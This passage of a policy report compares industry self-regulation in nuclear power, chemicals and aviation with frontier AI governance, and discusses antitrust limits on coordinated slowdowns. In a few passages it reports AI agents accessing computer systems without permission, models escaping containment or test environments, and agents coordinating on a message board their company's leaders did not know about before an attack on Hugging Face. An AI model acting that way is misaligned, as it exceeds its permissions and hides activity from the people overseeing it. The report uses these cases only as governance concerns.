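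The health groups that left the Responsibility Deal in 2013 had faced much the same situation. In both cases, health groups were willing to work with the industry while the government or the Commission also planned to act by other means, and they resigned when it dropped those plans. The resignations embarrassed the organisers and helped to end the Deal's alcohol network, but they did not bring back the policies. The Commission did not replace its strategy, and in 2019 Hawkins and McCambridge reported that minimum pricing in England was still stalled. Independent experts who join an AI working group on the understanding that legislation will follow could end up in the same position, and would have more influence if they said publicly, before joining, what would make them leave.

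## When industry groups work: nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

The resignations from the English and European alcohol groups fit the view that including companies helps only when they face pressure from outside the group. On this view, an industry group improves safety if it has measurable targets, outside checks on the results and penalties for members that fall short. The Responsibility Deal had some measurable targets but no inspectors or penalties, and most of the alcohol actions its partners listed were already under way.

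Three American industries provide a better test because they have decades of records on accidents or pollution. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Chemical companies adopted a shared code, and for years no outsider checked whether they followed it. Airline staff report near misses under rules that protect them from punishment.

### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known version of this theory in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They picture a regulator's powers as a pyramid. At the bottom, the regulator tries to persuade a company to improve. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally takes away the company's licence. Few companies reach the top, but knowing it exists gives them all a reason to respond to persuasion. An industry group can do much of the persuading and pass stubborn cases to the regulator.

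Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied self-regulation in the European paper and plastics industries and stressed the importance of the threat of legislation. Such a threat works best when carrying it out depends on how companies behave. Companies have little reason to behave well if a law is certain to pass anyway or has no chance of passing. Officials therefore need to be able to tell whether companies are behaving well, which is one reason measurable targets matter.

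Some scholars think an industry group can work without explicit penalties. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe three ways this might happen: poor performers may feel embarrassed in front of their peers, members may come to share new values, and companies may copy one another's best practices. Many economists instead expect two problems. Careless companies may join to hide among careful ones (adverse selection), and others may join and then neglect the work because nobody can see whether they are doing it (a form of moral hazard).

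### What Bryden and colleagues found in 36 agreements

*Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) examined 47 papers on 36 agreements. Half of the papers were about the environment. The agreements ranged from ones that companies could ignore without consequences to ones that were effectively compulsory.

Australia's Greenhouse Challenge put little pressure on companies. They chose their own actions to cut emissions and could use a logo in their marketing. Most of the projects were cheap and soon paid for themselves, or were ones the companies would have carried out anyway. Independent verifiers checked the results, but this achieved little because the targets were easy and companies that did too little faced no penalty.

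Belgian battery companies had much more to lose. In 1997 they agreed to collect and recycle batteries to avoid a new environmental tax. If they missed their targets, the tax would apply the following year and they would also pay a fine. The companies that took part sold at least 95 per cent of the country's batteries, and they always met or nearly met the targets.

Britain combined voluntary agreements with an existing energy tax. From 2001, companies could get an 80 per cent rebate on the tax if they agreed to certain environmental actions. Those that failed to comply lost the rebate for at least two years. In the first period, 88 per cent complied.

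High compliance can be misleading. An earlier British agreement on energy efficiency in the chemical industry began in 1997 but measured progress from 1990, and the companies had already achieved half the target by the start.

Bryden and colleagues concluded that agreements were more likely to work if they had substantial penalties, credible monitoring with publicity, or both. They did not assess the quality of each study in detail, and they found very little evidence on whether voluntary agreements work better than compulsory rules. Their conclusion also leaves open how much of the effect came from the agreements themselves. If a company saves energy to keep an 80 per cent tax rebate, the tax may be the main cause. However, a study that modelled a similar Danish scheme estimated that the agreement probably saved more energy than the full tax alone would have.

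### Nuclear power: inspections by other operators

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, because they realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the operators as "hostages of each other" (cited in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

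INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Their chief executives fill most of its board, and an advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews its work. The Frontier Model Forum has no known equivalent of this council.

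INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. The largest reviews traditionally involve 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other operators. They watch the plant's crew respond to a simulated emergency, examine areas such as maintenance and training, and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. INPO gives the plant an overall mark from 1 to 5, and the operator's chief executive hears the results in person.

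James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists "tough language", numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade also has to face peers at other companies who fear that the plant could ruin their businesses.

Poor marks can also cost operators money. Their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's evaluation reports and considers them when it sets premiums. A company must belong to INPO to buy a policy, according to Trout, so membership is not entirely voluntary.

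If a member ignores INPO's advice, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive, and then to the member's board. INPO can suspend a member that still does not respond. It also makes sure the NRC learns of any legal breach the member has failed to report.

INPO has used the regulator's power against its own members. King and Lenox report that it twice revealed its private assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO caused a plant owner's two most senior executives to be dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC. This is close to the regulatory pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, with an industry group doing most of the regulating at the lower levels.

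#### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants now perform very well. At the end of 2024, the median plant could produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents were close to record lows. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from its 2021 level.

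It is hard to say how much of the long-term improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. INPO executive Jeff Place gives the operators' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

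There is some evidence that INPO improved plant performance. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh was not a neutral witness, because he had used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections.

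INPO also had an easier task than a group that asks its members to give up profits. Place estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Suppose INPO recommends maintenance that costs a plant $4 million a year and prevents one shutdown every two years. The plant avoids an average of $5 million a year in shutdown costs, so the maintenance pays for itself. Many of INPO's recommendations may therefore be like the cheap safeguard in the two-firm example, which a company adopts once it knows how.

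Newer companies are less convinced. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit. Such companies did not live through Three Mile Island, and many have yet to build a reactor, so they have seen little financial benefit from INPO's advice.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had made the reactor, and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle out of court. INPO also keeps its evaluations confidential, to get frank answers from staff. The public can accept this more easily because the NRC does its own inspections and can observe some of INPO's.

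### Chemicals: a code without inspectors

The American chemical industry had a similar reason to act together. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, according to polls cited by King and Lenox. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

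In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it did not require any particular reduction in pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left each company to decide how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

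Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote their study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish one another.

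#### Pollution by members and non-members

American law requires many factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, so King and Lenox could test the programme without relying on the companies' reports to their association. They adjusted the release figures for how harmful each chemical is, then compared members with similar non-members before and after the programme began. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

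The association could still point to real progress, because the whole industry was becoming cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Michael Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. As a hypothetical example, if members cut their pollution by 30 per cent while similar non-members cut theirs by 35 per cent, a report on the members alone would make the programme look like a success.

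Membership may have made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. King and Lenox suggest that a common code can act as a "smoke screen", because a company can point to its membership instead of its results. But companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study could not fully account for.

Later research compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants and also found that membership brought no reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per unit of production rose by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-members'. For comparison, the average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by 6 per cent a year.

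The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In 2013 Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds. This may be because companies make more effort to follow safety advice when it protects their own workers and equipment than when it protects their neighbours. The estimate depends on a statistical method for separating the effect of membership from companies' reasons for joining, so it is less certain than a simple count of accidents.

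#### The change to outside certification

By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a single management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, the Duke Chronicle reported. It later required members to have their whole management system certified by outside auditors. The pollution studies examined the programme without outside certification, so they do not show whether certification helped.

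Certification has its own weaknesses. A company can have excellent procedures for managing waste and still produce a lot of it. The certifiers may also do their job badly. When Germany introduced certificates for businesses that dismantle old cars, some certifiers were badly qualified and had too little supervision, according to Bryden and colleagues. Many of the businesses they approved did not fully meet the standards.

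King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain "without explicit sanctions". At the time, Responsible Care had no penalties in practice, but it also had no pollution targets and no outside inspectors, so the study cannot show which of these would have helped most, or whether any of them would have worked alone.

### Aviation: reporting near misses without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

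The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

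Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes. A committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews each report and agrees on what to do. The regulator learns about mistakes that staff might otherwise hide, and in return it usually doesn't punish the staff who report them.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team uses accident investigations and, increasingly, data of this kind to decide what the whole industry should fix. Its members include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and the FAA. They set it up after a White House commission called in 1997 for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The team studied past crashes, estimated how much each possible safety measure would reduce the risk of death, and chose the most promising, which its members agreed to carry out voluntarily.

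#### What the accident figures show

According to the FAA, the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people. For almost 16 years after that, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67.

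The safety team deserves only part of the credit for the decline. Flying had been getting safer for decades through better engines, navigation and training. Many aircraft gained a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The safety team supported this system, but the FAA also made it compulsory. After the Colgan crash, Congress required new airline pilots to have much more experience.

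The timing also makes the team's record look better. The White House commission set its target after two disasters in 1996 that killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely even without a new group. Fatal crashes are rare enough for luck to matter too. A country that averages two a year would have none in about one year out of seven by chance.

The 2025 collision shows that reporting near misses is not enough if nobody acts on the reports. The National Transportation Safety Board found more than 15,000 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near Reagan airport, including 85 in which they came very close. The FAA had access to data that could have revealed the danger, but it did not move the helicopter route until after the crash.

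### How AI developers compare

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals before outside certification | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fate after an accident** | Strong. Three Mile Island hurt every operator. | Strong. Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation. | Fairly strong. Crashes can put people off flying. | Uncertain. A disaster could lead to strict laws for all, but customers can also switch to a rival. |
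| **Measurable outcome** | Shutdowns, output and radiation doses. | Toxic releases, but the code set no target. | Deaths and fatal accidents per flight. | No agreed measure. |
| **Inspection** | Experts from INPO and other operators visit about every two years. | Companies assessed themselves. | FAA inspectors check airlines, and analysts study near misses. | Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors. |
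| **Sanction** | Higher premiums, suspension from INPO or referral to the NRC. | Expulsion, which the association had never used. | The FAA can fine or ground an airline. | None in the accord. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. |
| **Regulator behind the group** | The NRC can shut a plant. | Government enforces pollution law but not the code. | The FAA licenses airlines and belongs to the safety team. | No US regulator licenses frontier models. |

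AI currently looks more like the chemical industry before certification than like nuclear power. The accord's outside auditors are an improvement on Responsible Care's self-assessments, but each company chooses its own auditor. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four approaches to governing AI systems while they are in use and finds that self-regulation without an independent certifier is the weakest. It says that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve the result. The planned standards authority could provide such independent checks if it certified auditors that the companies did not control.

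#### Where the comparison with nuclear power holds

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear power are often optimistic about borrowing its safety rules, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Some of this optimism is justified. Only a few companies build frontier models, so they could inspect one another without a large bureaucracy. Several have also had similar failures to contain their models, so one company's solution might help the rest.

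Inspections can also catch honest mistakes. Suppose five developers each decide separately whether a dangerous new type of model is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Trout calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues. It arises even if every developer cares only about the public good. A second opinion from a rival's engineers would reduce the risk, unless both companies' engineers were prone to the same mistakes.

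Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum might be the beginning of an equivalent to INPO but has "a very long way to go". INPO spends about $110 million a year, or $5 million per member, ten times what the Forum collected per founder in its first year. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan from operators, and expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

#### Where it fails

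The most serious difference is that there is no agreed way to measure AI safety. The group could count how often a company's AI agents reach a computer system they have no permission to enter. If one company had 12 such cases in 10,000 tests and another had 3, the first would need to explain its higher rate. But the companies might use tests of different difficulty, and a model that rarely breaks into computers might still help someone make a biological weapon. Nuclear engineers understand much better than AI developers do how a small failure, such as a stuck valve, can lead to a disaster.

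A count of reported incidents would be an even worse target. The company that looked hardest for problems would seem the most dangerous, and its rivals could improve their figures by looking less. Aviation avoids this by judging its overall success mainly on accidents and using near misses to find out what to fix.

AI companies also have more reason to compete on speed than nuclear operators did in 1979. Most American electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so they did not lose customers to rivals when they shut a plant for repairs. An AI company that delays a model might lose customers to a faster competitor. INPO's advice often saved operators money, whereas a long delay or a limit on training could be very expensive for an AI company. Based on the nuclear record, developers might accept inspections and share technical fixes, but there is much less reason to expect them to slow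 down.

Finally, frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a licence, so no agency can withdraw one. The government has used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a model, but those controls were not designed for safety inspections. If an AI group found a serious problem that a member refused to fix, it could tell officials or the public, but it could not rely on a regulator to order a shutdown. The group's warnings would be more effective if such a regulator existed.

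Insurance might supply some of this missing pressure. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, wants the government to require frontier developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. He would prefer them to use a single insurer that they jointly own, as nuclear operators do. Each developer would then have a financial reason to object if another took too many risks, and a careless developer could face higher premiums.

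However, insurers have little information about how often AI disasters might happen or what they would cost. Nuclear operators already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island melted down, so insurance alone did not prevent that accident. Trout himself thinks that INPO needed the NRC's backing. The co-chairman of the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly wanted an INPO for oil companies to come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

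### Singapore's proposal to share AI incidents

On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries try out a system for sharing information about AI incidents. He did so after an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Governments, businesses and other users of frontier models would share lessons from serious failures and near misses. Wong cited aviation as an example.

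A pilot programme would be a sensible start, because countries would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss and how to share details without helping attackers. It could also include governments and companies outside the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, such as Hugging Face.

The pilot's usefulness will depend on which countries take part. Thirty countries had signed the call for tighter control of frontier AI that led to Wong's proposal, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, had not. American and Chinese companies could still send reports voluntarily, but a government in Singapore or Norway would find it hard to make them do so.

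The trial would also need the features of the aviation system that make people willing to report. The published account of Wong's proposal leaves out who would receive the reports and whether companies would have any legal protection. NASA, which receives such reports in aviation, is a good model because it can study a pilot's mistake without having to decide on a punishment. Legal protection should be limited, as it is in aviation. A developer could be treated leniently for promptly reporting an accidental breach, but not for concealing one or causing serious harm.

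It also matters that aviation takes reports from individuals. Key leaders at OpenAI did not know about the message board that the company's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face, so a system that accepted reports only from companies would probably have received no report of it. If individuals could have reported, the staff who had noticed the board could have told a neutral body themselves, as pilots can report to NASA.

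## Do the groups hold back rivals and legislation?

A standing group can do harm outside its membership, whether or not it makes its members safer. Smaller developers may have to meet standards that larger ones designed for themselves, and legislators may put off legislating because the group exists. There is little evidence so far that AI groups have held back rivals, mainly because the standards that might do so do not exist yet. The evidence on legislation is mixed. California turned voluntary safety policies into law, while the White House settled for voluntary arrangements after a plan for a regulator stalled.

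### What US law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to exchanges of safety information and the writing of technical standards.

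An agreement between rivals not to compete can be illegal even if it is well-intentioned. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers whose members refused to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition unsafe. AI developers that agreed to train their models more slowly would probably have to make much the same argument.

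The table gives the likely treatment of some agreements that a working group might consider. A real case would depend on its details.

| What developers might agree to do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and attacks | Legal, if they leave out prices, release dates and product plans |
| Use a common safety test or incident form | Usually legal, if outsiders can use it too and each company stays free to do more |
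| Test one another's released models | Usually legal, with limits on how each company uses the results |
| Delay their next models by three months, or cap the computing power they use for training | Risky, because a court could see it as a limit on production |
| Refuse to deal with developers that reject the group's standard | Risky, because a court could see it as a boycott |

Companies that cooperate on safety can also break antitrust law if they agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting to such an agreement. An AI group would run the same risk if its members agreed that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

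Companies have good reason to be cautious, because customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A 2004 law spares standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government and use open, balanced procedures. The law does not extend this protection to participating companies, and a body run by three large developers might struggle to show that its procedures were balanced.

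### Amodei's waiver and the "moat digging" reply

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026, he asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on the pace of their work. The government would have to permit these discussions but would not have to take part.

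Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied three days later at Georgetown University. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. He compared this combination to "moat digging", according to Fladgate. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic.

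Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but the request seems to have grown afterwards. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let companies find out whether they could agree on a limit, while a broad exemption might also protect the limit itself and anything else they called a slowdown.

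OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it with them. Sam Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Amodei and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. Lehane was talking about safety discussions, many of which are already legal, while Amodei was talking about limits on the pace of development, which are legally much riskier. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding contract under which each would look for weaknesses in the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. Both companies evidently think existing law allows this.

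Some antitrust experts go further than OpenAI and say that existing legal doctrines would allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe. They cite a policy statement in which the antitrust authorities said that companies may share information on cybersecurity. That statement strongly supports exchanging warnings, but it is weak support for a joint limit on training, which would affect what customers can buy. A court might accept a short pause over one specific danger, such as a model that keeps escaping its test environment, but a company's lawyers could not promise that it would.

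Antitrust law therefore makes cooperation hardest where a group could help most. Companies can legally tell one another about a cheap safeguard like the one in the two-firm example, but an agreement to adopt an expensive one is more likely to be illegal if it reduces what they sell.

A waiver could answer part of Ferguson's objection if it expired after a year, covered only named subjects, and required officials to attend meetings and publish what the companies agreed. It would have to come from Congress to be fully effective. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, but their customers could still sue.

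If Congress ordered every frontier developer to slow down, the companies would avoid this problem because they would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement. Antitrust law also generally lets rivals lobby together for such a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Ferguson's suspicion about motives therefore matters politically more than legally.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

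Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their models more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Their lawyers want to represent other subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay the day he published it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said competitive pressure made it too hard for one company to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort.

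The plaintiffs object only to the companies slowing down by agreement. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their lead lawyer thinks AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements.

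The plaintiffs' case looks difficult on this evidence. Courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of an agreement, and endorsing an essay is not a promise to delay a model. Altman did promise to match Amodei's commitment on outside evaluators, but that commitment concerns who inspects the models, not how fast they improve. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers had lost something, and they sued only six days after the essay appeared. OpenAI cancelled a release later that month, but it said it did so because the model had failed internal safety tests.

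The suit could still affect the working groups. Lawyers may advise companies to avoid any discussion of timing, even when it would be legal. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal documents, those documents might show what the companies said to one another in private.

### The accord's promise to meet

The White House accord commits its six signatories to meeting to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The meetings are to be regular, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026).

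This clause gives the companies no legal protection, because the accord has no legal force and antitrust exemptions generally have to come from Congress. Companies were still seeking an exemption on 7 October, eight days after the signing, which suggests they did not think the accord had given them one.

Encouragement from officials would not be a defence for the meetings either. In the 1930s, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this approval did not make the scheme legal, because Congress had not given the officials authority to grant an exemption.

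In practice, the accord probably lowers the risk of antitrust suits from federal agencies. An administration that asked six companies to set safety standards is unlikely to sue them for meeting to do so, and the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that meets with them. But state attorneys general and customers can also bring antitrust cases, and a later administration could take a different view. Discussing auditors and internal controls is fairly safe for the companies, but comparing release dates at the same meetings would be much riskier.

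### Costs for smaller and open-model developers

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's proposal the latest attempt by established Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation. He objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that SaferAI rated, so the company might have to spend more than its rivals to meet a demanding standard.

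Compliance can be especially hard for developers of open models. A company that gives its model away may have little revenue to pay for audits. It also cannot monitor how people use the copies they download, or take those copies back, so it could not meet some duties at all. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect prohibit open release of any model it covered.

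The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford the regulation Amodei wants. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A smaller developer would need a smaller contract, but part of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the company's size. If a basic audit cost $10 million, it would take 10 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $100 million, and 0.1 per cent if it were $10 billion.

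Anthropic's answer, a legal framework it proposed in June 2026, would exempt smaller companies. Its duties would apply only to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up with revenue of $50 million and a research budget of $300 million would have none of these duties, even if it trained a very large model.

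These thresholds protect small companies well but leave a gap in safety. If the start-up released an open model as capable as Anthropic's, anyone could download it and no rule would require an outside evaluation. Anthropic wants to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what models can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. That would close the gap, but it would spare small open developers the full duties only until their models caught up with the leaders'. Public money for testing could help those that catch up.

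Compliance is also far from the largest cost of entering the market. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) lists the enormous sums needed for data centres and advanced chips, the few platforms that dominate distribution, and the difficulty of switching between suppliers. In August 2026 Ferguson himself called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. If he is right, a safety standard would have to be very expensive to hinder new entrants as much as chip prices do.

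A badly written standard can still exclude a rival whose product is cheap and good. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private association and vote at its annual meeting against allowing plastic pipes in its safety code, which many local governments adopted as law. The proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what the steel pipe makers had done. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do similar damage if it designed its tests on the assumption that developers always control access to their models, and if customers or insurers then required its approval.

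Such a standard could have more force if the sites that distribute models enforced it. Nvidia, which signed the accord, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would tie the site's users to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open, but if Hugging Face ever accepted only models that met an industry group's standard, developers who had never joined the group would in practice have to meet it too.

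Smaller developers already have a specific complaint about secrecy. On 4 August 2026 the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its plan for testing unreleased models, but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan reported two days later that smaller labs were unhappy. A developer that has not seen the tests cannot prepare for them as its larger rivals can. The government could fix this by publishing everything in the plan except details that would help attackers.

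### How voluntary groups might delay or prepare laws

A voluntary group could delay a law by reassuring people. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." After the White House meeting, Zuckerberg, who had opposed a regulator, wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. If voters and legislators agree with him, fewer of them will press for a law.

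The groups could also help bring about legislation, since the accord allows for its steps to become law later. Amodei wants companies to set standards while legislators work on a law.

Showing that a group delayed a law would require evidence that a bill or order was making progress and that officials stopped it because they thought the group was enough. Evidence that legislators relied on a group's work or copied it would help show that the group prepared the way for a law. The order of events alone is not enough to show either effect.

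### The White House order that stalled

The Trump administration was reluctant to regulate AI before the newer groups existed. In March 2026 it published a plan for legislation that began with stopping the states from regulating AI (Fortune's *The White House has a plan for AI regulation* (2026)). But by early May it was preparing to vet powerful new models, because Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could find security flaws so quickly (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)).

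Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May on testing such models, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June that he had since signed, without a ceremony, an order for voluntary testing.

A separate draft order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry then failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan. On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with their own body.

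The companies turned to a body without government oversight after the draft order had stalled, so that body cannot have caused the delay. Instead, the lack of a regulator seems to have led to the industry body.

There is better evidence that individual companies held the order back. By one account of the same reporting, Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed a regulator. Neither man's company is founding the new authority, and Nvidia was not on the Frontier Model Forum's membership list in 2025. They could lobby the president without belonging to a standing group. But their opposition held the order back only if it changed officials' minds, and the only reason Trump gave publicly for rejecting the earlier order was competition with China.

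The new authority could now delay government action. The White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. If so, officials are waiting for the industry, and there will be no regulator while the companies negotiate. But the account rests on unnamed sources, and the officials might have had no plans to act anyway.

The most serious delay would come from combining a voluntary accord with a ban on state laws, because Congress would be replacing existing rules with a promise. Amodei opposes such a broad ban, according to thezvi, although his company signed the accord.

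### Safety frameworks become law

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023, and most leading developers had followed by early 2025, after the Seoul summit. On 29 September 2025 California's governor signed SB-53, which made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

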